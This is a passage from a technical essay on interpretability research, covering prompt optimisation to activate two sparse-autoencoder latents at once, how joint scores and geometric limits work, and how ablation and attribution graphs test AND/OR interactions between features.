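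Olah and colleagues caution that they have almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions, and that interpolation covers a few directions while hundreds interact in a real network. They also found that random directions were interpretable less often than single neurons, so adding two interpretable targets might give a direction with no clear meaning of its own.

Images also have more room to accommodate both targets. The targets in these series were channels, which apply the same detector at every position in the image, so one corner can activate one channel and the opposite corner the other. Both published trials on language models instead optimised prompts to make two latents active at a single token.

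### Cannabis and Wonder Woman

In the earlier trial, from 2024, Shabalin and colleagues, whose scoring function Cardoso and colleagues later adopted, used two latents from the same layer-10 SAE for GPT-2 Small. Latent 234, which they had picked arbitrarily, responds to text about legalisation, such as that of cannabis, and latent 17165 responds to Wonder Woman. For latent 234 alone, EPO had found a mostly readable prompt at the first attempt, and this prompt activated the latent more strongly than anything in a corpus of three million tokens.

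Activating the pair together was much harder. With a reasonable weight on the fluency penalty, EPO found no prompt that activated both latents on one token. It succeeded only when the researchers made the weight very low. Both latents were then highly active on the token "Wonder", though neither was as active as it could be alone.

For comparison, the researchers spent a few minutes trying to write such a prompt themselves and came up with "Latest: Wonder Woman campaigns for cannabis. If cannabis was legalized Wonder-weed". In "Wonder-weed", the Wonder Woman latent was active only on "Wonder-" and the legalisation latent only on "weed", although a human reader would say that the prompt combines the two subjects perfectly well.

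The word "cannabis" appears twice before "Wonder-", but that context evidently wasn't enough to activate the legalisation latent at that token. EPO found a different context that was, which is a modest success for the method. However, this is only one pair, and a few minutes of human effort is a weak baseline. The result also gives little idea of how two subjects combine in ordinary text, because it required nearly removing the term that keeps prompts close to such text.

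### Combining two activations into one score

A search has to rank its candidates, so it needs one number for each prompt. Shabalin and colleagues tried the sum of the two activations, the minimum and the maximum before they settled on a function based on the $L_{0.1}$ norm:

$$N(a,b)=\left(a^{0.1}+b^{0.1}\right)^{10}$$

(Mathematicians reserve the word "norm" for exponents of at least 1, but the papers use it here too.) The maximum is no use for finding a pair, since a prompt can score well on it with one latent switched off. The other three functions rank prompts quite differently:

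| Activations | Sum | Minimum | $L_{0.1}$ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 5 | 5,120 |
| 20 and 1 | 21 | 1 | 5,121 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The sum of two latents' activations is the same whether both are 5 or one is 10 and the other is 0. When both latents belong to the same SAE and both are active, their sum is $(w_1+w_2)\cdot x$ plus a constant, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the latents' encoder directions and $x$ is the SAE's input. Maximising the sum is then the same as maximising the projection of $x$ onto a single new direction, $w_1+w_2$.

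Scoring a prompt by the minimum of the two activations guarantees balance, but raising only the stronger latent's activation doesn't improve the score. If the activations are 20 and 1, a token swap that raises the 20 to 30 leaves the score at 1, and the gradient only carries information about the weaker latent.

The norm lies between these two. Its values are large because of a constant factor. When both activations equal $a$, the score is $2^{10}a$, or $1{,}024a$. Dividing by 1,024 turns the norm into a kind of average, which is 5.00 for both of the first two rows and 0.01 for the last. The geometric mean $\sqrt{ab}$ gives 5, 4.47 and 0. The norm behaves much like a geometric mean, so doubling one activation roughly makes up for halving the other. A high score doesn't guarantee that the two latents are equally active, because a prompt with activations of 20 and 1 scores about the same as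 one with 5 and 5.

The gradient shows how the norm pushes towards balance:

$$\nabla N=\left(\frac{N}{a}\right)^{0.9}\nabla a+\left(\frac{N}{b}\right)^{0.9}\nabla b$$

When the two latents have activations of 20 and 1, a small increase in the weaker one raises the objective $20^{0.9}\approx 14.8$ times as much as the same increase in the stronger one. If the objective were the sum of the activations, both increases would raise it equally.

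The factor of 1,024 also weakens the fluency penalty relative to the activations. ADAPT's highest penalty weight in the single-latent experiments was 3, which subtracts 27 points from a prompt with a cross-entropy of 9, a large deduction when a single latent has an activation of 50. With the norm, two activations of 50 score 51,200, and lowering both by 0.03 reduces the score by more than the whole penalty. Cardoso and colleagues don't say whether they adjusted the weight for pairs. If they didn't, the penalty had almost no influence on the result. Using the average instead of the raw norm would fix this.

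Shabalin and colleagues also modified the norm to deal with latents that are switched off:

$$\left(\text{ReLU}(a+c)^{0.1}+\text{ReLU}(b+c)^{0.1}\right)^{10}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the values before the SAE's activation function, so they can be negative. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which prevents a very negative value from dominating the score. The offset $c$ gives the search a gradient to follow when a latent is slightly below zero.

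However, the offset reduces the penalty for imbalance. With $c=1$, activations of 10 and 0 score 3,649 instead of 10, compared with 6,144 for 5 and 5. Activations of 30 and 0 score 6,602, so a prompt that leaves one latent off can score higher than a balanced one. An offset helps start a search, but it would be safer to remove it once both latents are active, and to report the two activations separately either way.

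### Why the scale of each latent matters

An activation of 5 is rarely equally strong for both latents, although the examples so far treat it that way. Suppose latent A has a dataset maximum of 100 and latent B has a dataset maximum of 10, and compare three hypothetical prompts. Prompt P brings both latents to half their maximum, Q brings A to its maximum and B to a fifth of its maximum, and R brings A to a tenth and B to nine tenths. The scaled columns use each activation divided by the latent's dataset maximum.

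| Prompt | A, B | Sum | Minimum | Norm | Scaled sum | Scaled minimum | Scaled norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50, 5 | 55 | 5 | 17,298 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 512 |
| Q | 100, 2 | 102 | 2 | 17,513 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 473 |
| R | 10, 9 | 19 | 9 | 9,716 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 326 |

Without scaling, none of the functions ranks P first. The minimum does particularly badly, because it ranks R first, even though A is barely active there. The norm ranks Q first by a narrow margin. After scaling, the minimum and the norm rank P first, while the sum still ranks Q first.

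An exact geometric mean would rank the prompts the same way with or without scaling, because dividing one latent's activations by a constant changes every prompt's score by the same factor. The norm only approximates the geometric mean, and the approximation gets worse as the difference between the two activations grows. Scaling by the dataset maximum takes almost no extra computation when the maximum is already known, and it turns each activation into the activation ratio that researchers use for single latents. However, any error in the recorded maximum carries over to the ratio.

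In their single-latent experiments on Gemma, Shabalin and colleagues measured the dot product of the residual stream with a latent's direction, leaving out the SAE's bias and scaling factor. This puts all latents on the same numerical scale, but they can still differ in how high their values normally go, so the dataset maximum seems the better choice for scaling pairs.

### Three pairs in Gemma 2 2B

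The second trial is the one in the ADAPT paper. Cardoso and colleagues used the $L_{0.1}$ norm, without an offset in their formula, on latents from layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They divide the latents into local ones, which are active on a few particular tokens, and ones that stay active across a wide context. They present three optimised prompts:

| Latents | Type | Optimised prompt |
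|---|---|---|
| Marvel films (823) and "bit" or "little" (2738) | wide and local | nearby Avenger/avenulla Rd Avengers is bits |
| "syn" and its variants (1264) and magnets (154) | local and wide | ul magnetism currently ( determinediuminium, syn |
| Marvel films (823) and magnets (154) | wide and wide | times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the |

ADAPT reads both activations at the last token. The first two prompts end with the text that activates the local latent ("bits" and "syn"), and their earlier tokens provide the subject for the other latent. The third prompt ends in "the", which is unrelated to Marvel or magnets, but it can still work because both latents stay active for some time after the words that activate them.

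Cardoso and colleagues single out "Stark magnet" as the most notable result, because it fits both patterns in two words (Tony Stark is the Marvel character Iron Man). The combination is perhaps less surprising than it looks, since Stark has an electromagnet in his chest in the first *Iron Man* film, and a plot summary could easily mention both. The prompt alone isn't enough to tell whether it reflects an association the model learned from such texts or whether ADAPT put together two words that each work separately.

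The paper reports that the prompts activate both latents, but it gives no activation values, so we can't tell whether "Stark magnet" brought each latent to 90% of its dataset maximum or to 10%. The values matter because the norm can be high even when the two activations are very unequal. The paper also reports that some pairs failed, but not how many were tried, so we can't calculate a success rate. It doesn't report how much the results varied between runs.

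There is no baseline either, although two would be easy to add. For a wide latent and a local one, a researcher could take a passage about the Avengers and put "a bit" at the end. If this simple prompt activates both latents about as strongly, the search has contributed little.

The other baseline is dataset search with the same score. Neuronpedia lists a magnetism latent at layer 25 that is active on 1.892% of tokens and a Marvel latent at layer 18 that is active on 0.160%. These aren't the latents from the trial, and they come from different layers. But if the trial's latents had similar frequencies and were independent, about 140 of the 4.7 million tokens that Neuronpedia uses for its dashboards would activate both. A corpus search would then have found plenty of joint examples to compare with ADAPT's prompt, and the argument that such examples are rare would apply only to those with strong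 activations.

### How high can both activations go at one token?

When both latents have to be active on one token, there is a geometric limit on how high they can go together. We can derive it from the definitions without any experiment. Let $h$ be the residual stream vector at that token, with length $R$, and let $u$ and $v$ be the two encoder directions, scaled to length 1. Their cosine similarity is $r=u\cdot v$. Suppose that $h$ has the same projection $m$ onto both directions, so that $m=u\cdot h=v\cdot h$. Then $m$ is also the average of the two projections:

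$$m=\tfrac12(u+v)\cdot h\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\lVert u+v\rVert\,R$$

The dot product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, which gives the inequality. The squared length of $u+v$ is $1+1+2r$, and therefore

$$m\le R\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

The projections reach the limit when $h$ points halfway between the two directions. If the projections are unequal, the limit still applies to the smaller one, since it can't exceed their average.

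If the two directions are perpendicular ($r=0$), the projections can each reach at most 71% of $R$ at the same time, whereas a single one could reach all of it. The limit is 87% at $r=0.5$ and 50% at $r=-0.5$. If the directions are exactly opposite, no vector has a positive projection onto both.

The loss can be larger after the SAE applies its bias. Suppose $R=100$ and each latent's activation is its projection minus 50. One latent alone could reach 50, but two perpendicular latents together could each reach only $70.7-50=20.7$, 41% as much. If the SAE subtracted 75 instead, the two could never be active together at this length, though each could be active alone.

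This limit probably seldom causes a failure. It only matters if a latent's best prompt makes the residual stream point very close to the latent's direction. If two perpendicular latents each reach their maximum at a cosine of 0.3, one vector can give both their full maximum and still have 82% of its squared length left for everything else. Over a hundred latents are active at a typical token in the layer-25 SAE, so most of them must account for a small part of the vector, though a latent near its maximum accounts for more. The length $R$ also varies between prompts, so a longer vector can make up for some of the loss.

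The choice of tokens is a more likely obstacle. Cardoso and colleagues explain their failures by noting that two patterns can be mutually exclusive, especially if both latents are local. The latents for "bit" and "syn" each respond to particular tokens, and the last position holds only one token. The vector halfway between their directions exists mathematically, but there may be no prompt that makes the model produce it. They succeeded with pairs of one local and one wide latent, and with the Marvel and magnet pair, where both were wide.

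The cannabis and Wonder Woman pair is a partial exception. In the handwritten prompt, each latent was active on its own word and off on the other's, much as one would expect of two local latents, but EPO found a prompt where both were active on "Wonder". A failed search therefore doesn't establish that two latents are incompatible. EPO's results can depend heavily on the random start even with a single target, and a pair is harder because the search has to find both patterns before it can improve their combination. Arguing that a pair is impossible would require at least repeated runs and successful runs on other pairs known to be active together in the corpus.

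One could also drop the requirement that both latents be active on the same token, and score each latent at whichever token activates it most. Writing $a_j$ and $b_j$ for the activations at token $j$, and using the minimum to combine them, the two versions of the score are related like this:

$$\max_j\,\min(a_j,b_j)\;\le\;\min\left(\max_j a_j,\ \max_j b_j\right)$$

The handwritten "Wonder-weed" prompt does badly on the left-hand score and well on the right-hand one. The geometric limit no longer applies because the two activations come from different vectors.

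But the right-hand score is almost too easy to raise. Putting the best prompt for B after the best prompt for A will often give a high joint score, even if the two prompts are unrelated. Attention only carries information forwards, so A's activation stays exactly as it was. B's activation may change because of the new text in front of it, but for a local latent the change will often be small. A length limit or a fluency penalty would make this harder, but neither requires the two latents to be related.

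## Does a prompt that activates two features show how they interact?

ADAPT's "Stark magnet" prompt activates a latent for Marvel films and a latent for magnets at the same token, and it is tempting to see it as a picture of the two working together. That could mean three quite different things:

- The latents *can* be active together, meaning that at least one text activates both.
- They *tend* to be active together in ordinary text, more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
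- They are *causally connected*, meaning that one changes the other's activation, or that both change some later feature or the model's output.

A prompt that activates two latents shows that they can be active together. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary text, because the search was designed to find an exceptional case. It also doesn't show whether either latent affects the other, because the prompt causes both activations and they can occur together without any interaction.

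Frequent joint activity doesn't show whether one latent affects another either. A latent for oven temperatures and a latent for quantities of flour would often be active in the same passages simply because recipes contain both. A causal connection can even make joint activity rarer. If an early latent suppresses a later one, a search for a prompt that activates both may fail.

### Latents from the same layer

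Both published trials used pairs of latents from a single layer, which rules out one kind of connection from the start. An SAE reads the residual stream at one point in the model, and nothing that the model has written there comes back within the same forward pass. Two latents of the same SAE therefore can't affect each other, at the same token or at different ones. (When the model generates text, a latent can influence the next token, which then influences everything after it, but that takes another pass.)

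An experiment can still make it look as if they do. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe a latent as a pair of directions: the encoder direction reads from the residual stream and the decoder direction writes to it. Suppose we subtract latent $a$'s contribution from the residual stream and run the encoder again. The input to latent $b$'s activation function then falls by

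$$z_a\,(w_b\cdot d_a)$$

where $z_a$ is $a$'s activation, $d_a$ its decoder direction and $w_b$ the encoder direction of $b$. With an activation of 40 and a dot product of 0.1, the drop is 4, which could be enough to switch $b$ off. But this comes from the overlap between two directions in the SAE's dictionary. No part of the model has passed anything from $a$ to $b$.

Latents from one layer can share a cause in an earlier layer, or act together on something later. In the ADAPT trial, the latents came from the last layer, which is followed only by some rescaling and the conversion to next-token probabilities. The Marvel and magnet latents could therefore both make some word more likely, but they could not activate any later latents. Slightly more computation followed the cannabis and Wonder Woman pair, since GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, but the search's score didn't measure anything after layer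 10 except fluency.

Cardoso and colleagues presented their trial to illustrate ADAPT's versatility, and it does. But it could not have shown a circuit, no matter how well the search had worked.

### Four circuits with the same joint prompt

The causal question would remain open even with latents from suitable layers and a perfect search. Let features $a$ and $b$ each be either 0 or 1, and let $c$ be a feature in a later layer. The table shows four ways $c$ might depend on them. The subscripts give the values of $a$ and $b$, so $c_{10}$ is the activation of $c$ when $a$ is active and $b$ is not.

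| How the model computes $c$ | $c_{00}$ | $c_{10}$ | $c_{01}$ | $c_{11}$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1.5)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a+b$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| $\min(1,\,a+b)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| $a$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A joint prompt sets $a=b=1$, so we see only the $c_{11}$ column. There $c$ is active in all four cases, including the bottom row, where $b$ has no effect on it. The size of the activation doesn't help much. It is 1 when either feature is enough and also when $b$ is irrelevant, and in a real model we wouldn't know the weights in advance, so a 2 or a 0.5 would be no easier to interpret.

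The interaction in the last column combines all four cells:

$$I=c_{11}-c_{10}-c_{01}+c_{00}=(c_{11}-c_{01})-(c_{10}-c_{00})$$

The right-hand side is the effect of $a$ on $c$ when $b$ is active, minus its effect when $b$ is inactive. If $c$ activates only when both features are active (an AND), $I$ is positive. If either feature is enough (an OR), $I$ is negative, because activating one feature has no effect once the other is active. $I$ is zero both when the effects add and when $b$ has no effect. The single-feature cell $c_{01}$ distinguishes these two cases, since it is 1 if $b$ contributes and 0 if it doesn't.

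For the ADAPT pairs, we can guess the answer without running an experiment. The last step from the residual stream to the logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) is a matrix multiplication, which is linear. Apart from the rescaling, the effects of two layer-25 latents on any logit therefore add, so there could be little AND or OR interaction between them at that step.

The interaction also depends on how $c$ is measured. When a model is choosing between two words, the probability of the first depends only on the difference between their logits. If $a$ and $b$ each add 2 to this difference, the interaction in logits is zero. The interaction in probabilities depends on where the difference starts. If it starts at −4, the four probabilities are 0.02, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.50, and the interaction is 0.28, which looks like an AND. If it starts at 0, they are 0.50, 0.88, 0.88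 and 0.98, and the interaction is −0.28, which looks like an OR.

### Filling in the missing cells

One way to get the other three values is to write three more prompts: one that activates $a$ without $b$, one that activates $b$ without $a$, and one that activates neither. Another is to keep the joint prompt and run the model three more times, ablating $a$ alone, $b$ alone, and both together.

Liu and Deng's version of ablation sets one latent's activation to zero on a prompt where it is active. This amounts to subtracting the activation times the decoder direction from the residual stream, leaving the rest of the stream at that layer unchanged. They tested this in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 100 latents per layer whose directions corresponded to a coherent group of tokens, such as different forms of the word "trust". They paired each one with a latent from the same layer that was active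 at the same position and made a contribution of similar size, but did not correspond to a coherent group of tokens. They measured the logit of the token most closely associated with the coherent latent. Removing the coherent latent changed this logit more than removing its partner did in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for the coherent latents and from 0.02 to 0.13 for their partners.

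In a real model, the bottom row of the table would look roughly like this, with two latents active together and only one mattering for the output in question. The comparison is somewhat one-sided because the researchers chose the token to suit one latent of each pair, and the other may matter a great deal for something else.

*Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) fills in the cells by changing the text. It measures how a sentiment classifier's score changes when different words follow the baseline, the unfinished sentence "this movie is". For "not bad", the four cells are the baseline, "not" alone, "bad" alone, and both. The model associates each word with negative sentiment, so adding their effects would predict a very negative score. Instead, the words have a strong positive interaction, which reflects the negation. In "horribly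 bad", the two words' effects are largely redundant, and in "really bad", the word "bad" has a strong negative effect of its own.

Editing the text works well here because the question is about words. With latents, an edit and an ablation can disagree, and either can be misleading. Suppose the words that activate $b$ also activate another latent, and $c$ responds to that latent and not to $b$. Deleting the words lowers $c$, while ablating $b$ leaves it unchanged, so the edit makes $b$ look important when it isn't. But we would get the same two results if the other latent carried the same information to $c$ as $b$ does. Then the ablation would be misleading, because the model does use the information that $b$ represents.

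Duplication of this kind seems common. In the experiments of *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), each SAE feature corresponded to at most one concept, but each concept was spread across many features. Steering with a single feature also tended to affect many concepts, so intervening on one latent is less precise than it sounds. Ablation may also create effects that no text would. For example, setting the Marvel latent to exactly zero on a passage about the Avengers, while leaving everything that normally accompanies it intact, may put the model in a state it has never been in before.

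If an edit and an ablation give the same result, that is better evidence than either alone. If the results differ, one can check which other latents the edit switched off and ablate those too.

### How often latents occur together

It takes a corpus to find out whether two latents tend to be active together. Clarke and colleagues found clusters of latents that often occur together, and also many pairs that do so much less often than chance predicts. They also compared SAEs of seven sizes, from 768 latents to 49,152, on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. As the SAEs grew, joint activity became rarer and the clusters became smaller. How strongly two latents co-occur therefore depends partly on the size of the SAE, which the researcher chooses.

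In one of their clusters, two latents are active together but don't affect each other, because they belong to the same SAE. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent responds to "some of" and the other to "all of". Both are active on "most of", and their relative strengths follow the quantity: the "some of" latent is stronger on "many of", and the "all of" latent is stronger on "almost all of". They look like two readings of a single underlying quantity. A joint prompt for this pair would probably contain "most of", which would give a clue to what the combination represents but wouldn't help explain what the model does with it.

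Joint activity can also reveal that a label is wrong. In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, Clarke and colleagues found a cluster of latents for the days of the week. One looked like a second latent for Tuesday when they examined it alone, but within the cluster it was active alongside the latent for any day whose token had no leading space.

More recent studies use more refined statistics. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) records whether each feature was active in each text sample and scores pairs by their mutual information, which is high when the state of one feature helps to predict the state of the other. Grouping the features linked by the top one percent of pairs produced 814 clusters of four or more features. Much like the table above, the formula uses the four joint states of $a$ and $b$, but it includes only how often each state occurred and does not involve $c$.

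Simple counts have another weakness, which is that two features may go together only because both go with a third. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) addresses this with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

$$P(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i+\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,s_i s_j\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ records whether feature $i$ is active, $h_i$ accounts for how common it is, and $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly $i$ and $j$ go together after accounting for all the other features. Accounting for those features removes many indirect correlations, but $J_{ij}$ still isn't causal evidence, because it is the same in both directions and comes from observed activations without any intervention.

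The negative couplings matter for interpreting failed searches. They appear when several features divide a continuous property between them, each covering its own part of the range. These features are closely related but rarely active together. If a joint search fails on them, the failure reflects how the SAE divided the property, but it could easily be mistaken for a conflict within the model.

How often two features occur together may be a poor guide to how strongly they interact, and so to which pairs researchers should test. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. An ordinary SAE adds up the directions of its active latents, so with one latent for "star" and one for "coffee" it can't distinguish the name Starbucks from a text that mentions both, and it needs a separate latent for the name. PolySAE adds terms to the decoder that depend on the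 products of two or three activations, and learns how much each combination contributes. The learned strengths had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the latents occurred together. For the covariance of ordinary SAE latents the correlation was 0.82, but a high figure is expected there because covariance largely measures joint activity.

PolySAE's interactions describe how a dictionary reconstructs the activations at one layer, so they aren't connections in a circuit. Still, Koromilas and colleagues found that steering along the learned directions moved the model's output towards the combined meaning. If interactions in circuits are similar, the features that occur together most often won't necessarily be the most interesting pairs.

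*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) directly compares joint activity with causal effects, though in models trained on gene activity in single cells, not in language models. It reports that 91% to 95% of the features at the receiving end of causal connections were also targets in a separate graph of statistical co-activation, and presents this as validation of both methods. But the two analyses had no source features in common, so the overlap can't show that any particular causal connection matched a statistical one.

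### AND and OR structure in language models

Researchers have found both AND-like and OR-like structure in language models, mainly in GPT-2 Small and mainly among attention heads and MLPs. There is much less evidence of either among SAE latents.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains why the choice of experiment affects which structure researchers find. In noising, the researcher runs the model on a normal prompt and replaces one component's activation with its value from a corrupted prompt, such as one with a name changed. In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and restores one component's normal value. Noising therefore starts from $c_{11}$ and denoising from $c_{00}$. With an AND, noising $a$ lowers $c$ by 0.5, while denoising $a$ leaves $c$ unchanged because $b$ is still missing. With an OR, noising $a$ leaves $c$ unchanged because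 $b$ is still there, while denoising $a$ raises $c$ by 1. The first bracket in the formula for $I$ is the noising effect and the second is the denoising effect, so doing both experiments gives the interaction.

Most methods for finding circuits use only noising, so they tend to miss ORs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) demonstrated the problem on a one-layer transformer with two attention heads that feed into $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x-y)$, which equals $\min(1,\,x+y)$ when both inputs are 0 or 1. None of the three methods the paper studied identified both heads.

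Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, run both noising and denoising and sort connections by which method finds them. Connections found only by noising count as AND, those found only by denoising count as OR, and those found by both count as ADDER, meaning that their effects add up. They checked the sorting on a task where GPT-2 Small has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They removed either one or two connections into the same component, repeated this 30 times for each component, and measured how much the output changed. Removing two AND connections had about the same effect as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections had a much larger effect than removing one. Removing one OR connection did little, but the sorting nearly guarantees this, because a connection only counts as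 OR if noising failed to find it.

The AND connections mostly joined components with different functions. For example, induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text, needed input both from heads that detect repeated tokens and from heads that track the previous token. The OR connections nearly always came from components with the same function, which suggests these components are interchangeable or serve as backups. The ADDER connections contributed most to the output.

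This work leaves it unclear how common each type is. One search method found nearly equal numbers of all three, while the other two found far fewer OR connections. Chen and colleagues also had to assume that the noising and denoising circuits should contain the same number of connections. If one circuit is much larger, some additive connections end up in the wrong category.

Two studies from 2026 measure OR-like structure more directly. On the same task, GPT-2 Small has attention heads that copy the correct name to the output, and backup heads that have a larger effect once those are ablated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that ablating all eleven heads together reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 1.30, from 2.57. The effects of ablating each head alone added up to 0.67. For eleven randomly chosen heads, the joint effect was about equal to the sum.

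The other study, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), looked at pairs of MLPs on a task where the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the logit difference between right and wrong answers by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. The two MLPs overlap in function, so ablating one has a larger effect when the other is already ablated.

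The signs are easy to confuse here, because ablation measures how far $c$ falls from $c_{11}$. The joint effect minus the two single effects is

$$(c_{11}-c_{00})-(c_{11}-c_{01})-(c_{11}-c_{10})=-I$$

A joint ablation with a larger effect than the sum of the separate ablations therefore points to an OR, and one with a smaller effect is consistent with an AND. In the top row of the table, ablating either feature alone or both together causes a drop of 0.5.

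*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), another study of a model of gene activity, appears to get this backwards. It ablated SAE features in groups of three and examined 5,000 effects on other features. The joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94.1% of cases and larger in 0.14%. The paper infers that the model contains no gates that need several features at once. But such gates would make the joint effect smaller than the sum, so this result can't rule them out. (It doesn't show that they exist either, since there are other reasons why effects might fall short of the sum.)

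One of those other reasons is a chain. If $a$ activates $b$ and $b$ activates $c$, ablating either $a$ or $b$ switches $c$ off, and ablating both does nothing more. With activations of 0 or 1, $c$ is 1 when neither is ablated and 0 in the other three cells, so the interaction is 1, just as it might be for an AND. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found this pattern for MLP 0 with each of the next three MLPs, and for MLP 1 with MLP 3. Distinguishing a chain from an AND also requires checking whether $b$ changes when $a$ is ablated. Latents from the same layer can't form a chain, so the four-cell test is easier to interpret for them. Such pairs are well suited to finding joint effects on something later in the model, but not connections from one latent to the other.

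For larger groups of SAE features, *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes a measure called the SAE Additivity Residual. The method keeps random subsets of a prompt's features and records how the model's behaviour changes. The residual is the share of the variance that a sum of individual effects can't explain. If each feature has an even chance of staying active, we calculate a residual of one third for both the AND and the OR circuits in the table, and zero for the other two. The residual can detect an interaction but can't show which kind it is, because a share of variance has no sign. Identifying the kind requires the signed effects of pairs, which the paper also defines.

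### The case for joint prompts

The four-cell test by ablation needs a prompt on which both features are active, and for rare pairs a corpus may not contain one. A researcher could instead take an ordinary prompt and force both activations to high values, but this may create a state that no text would produce. A joint prompt activates both features using real tokens, without intervening on the model. If the low correlation that Koromilas and colleagues found also holds for circuits, many strong interactions may involve features that seldom occur together. Optimisation could produce test prompts for these pairs that a dataset search can't find.

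A failed search can also be useful if it is convincing evidence that no prompt can activate two latents at the same token, because then nobody needs to explain what they do together there. Ruling out pairs this way would save a lot of work, since the 16,384 latents of one Gemma Scope SAE form about 134 million pairs.

Successful prompts can also suggest what to test. For example, given "Stark magnet", the model may combine Marvel and magnets to predict words such as "reactor", after the device in Iron Man's chest. One could test this with similar latents from an earlier layer, since later layers could still combine them. The test would take four runs: one with neither latent ablated, one with each ablated alone, and one with both ablated. If ablating either latent alone lowered the logit for "reactor" by as much as ablating both, that would be evidence of an AND.

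Even then, the result would apply to one rather strange piece of text. The interaction may depend on which other latents are active, so the test would need repeating on several dissimilar joint prompts, and on ordinary passages that activate both features if the corpus has any.

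## How are circuits explained today?

The four-run test covers one pair of latents at a time, but even a short prompt can activate a hundred or more at every token. Circuit tracing, the method behind the Dallas example, handles all of them together for a single prompt. It estimates the direct effect of each active latent on each later one, and keeps the latents and effects that matter most for the output in an attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues published the method in March 2025, and an open-source library, *Circuit-Tracer*, implements it for models with up to 14 billion parameters.

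### Replacing the MLPs

The first step is to replace the MLPs, whose neurons are mostly polysemantic, with transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version needed only latents in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the model does use seven steps, the graph omits them.

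With this substitution, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model reproduced the model's most likely next token on only half of the test prompts, all of which the model itself completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The researchers therefore make two corrections for each prompt they study. They add back the transcoder's errors as "error nodes", which affect later steps but are left unexplained. They also freeze the normalisation factors and the attention patterns, which are the weights that determine how much each token takes from each earlier one.

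With these corrections, the substitute produces exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. It may still compute that output differently, so the method ends with experiments on the original model.

### The attribution formula

After the freezing, the only nonlinear steps left are the latents' own activation functions. Everything between one latent and the next is multiplication and addition, so the direct effect of a source latent $s$ on a target latent $t$ is

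$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of the connection. If both latents are at the same token, and we leave out attention and the fixed rescaling, the weight is

$$w_{s\to t}=d_s\cdot w_t$$

with $d_s$ as the decoder direction of $s$ and $w_t$ as the encoder direction of $t$. (For a cross-layer latent, $d_s$ is the sum of what it writes at all the layers before $t$.) The same product appeared earlier for two latents of one SAE, where it was only an artefact of overlapping directions. Here $t$ reads the stream at a later layer than $s$ writes to it, so the product can describe something that the model really passes on.

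If the latents are at different tokens, the signal has to travel through an attention head. A frozen head multiplies the vector at the earlier token by a fixed matrix $O$ and a fixed attention weight $\alpha$, which gives

$$w_{s\to t}=\alpha\,(w_t\cdot O\,d_s)$$

The full weight is the sum over all such routes, including those through several heads. One backward pass through the frozen model from $t$ gives the weights from all earlier latents.

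The effects on a target add up to the input of its activation function:

$$h_t=\sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

The numbers in this example are invented. A latent that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 from a Texas latent with an activation of 10 and a weight of 0.3, and 2 from a "say a capital" latent with an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.4. Everything else contributes −1, so the total input is 4. The activation function outputs this value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold, and outputs zero otherwise.

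If the threshold is 2.5, the Austin latent is active only with both inputs. The total is 1 without Texas and 2 without "say a capital", both below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the latent stays active when we remove either input. The edges in the attribution graph have the same values in both cases, so they show how much each latent contributed, but not whether the target would have been active without it. To distinguish an AND from a simple sum, we also need the threshold or the missing cells of the four-run test.

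### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the next step is to decide which nodes matter. Ameisen and colleagues take the size of each effect, ignoring its sign, and scale the effects on each target to sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the effects along it. If Texas supplies 60% of the Austin latent's input, and the Austin latent supplies 50% of the input to the output node, the path from Texas through that latent has a strength of 30%. With $M$ as the matrix of scaled effects, the total influence of each node on each other node is

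$$B=M+M^2+M^3+\dots=(I-M)^{-1}-I$$

The first term covers direct effects, the second covers paths with two steps, and so on. Pruning drops nodes with little influence on the output. With the default settings, it typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

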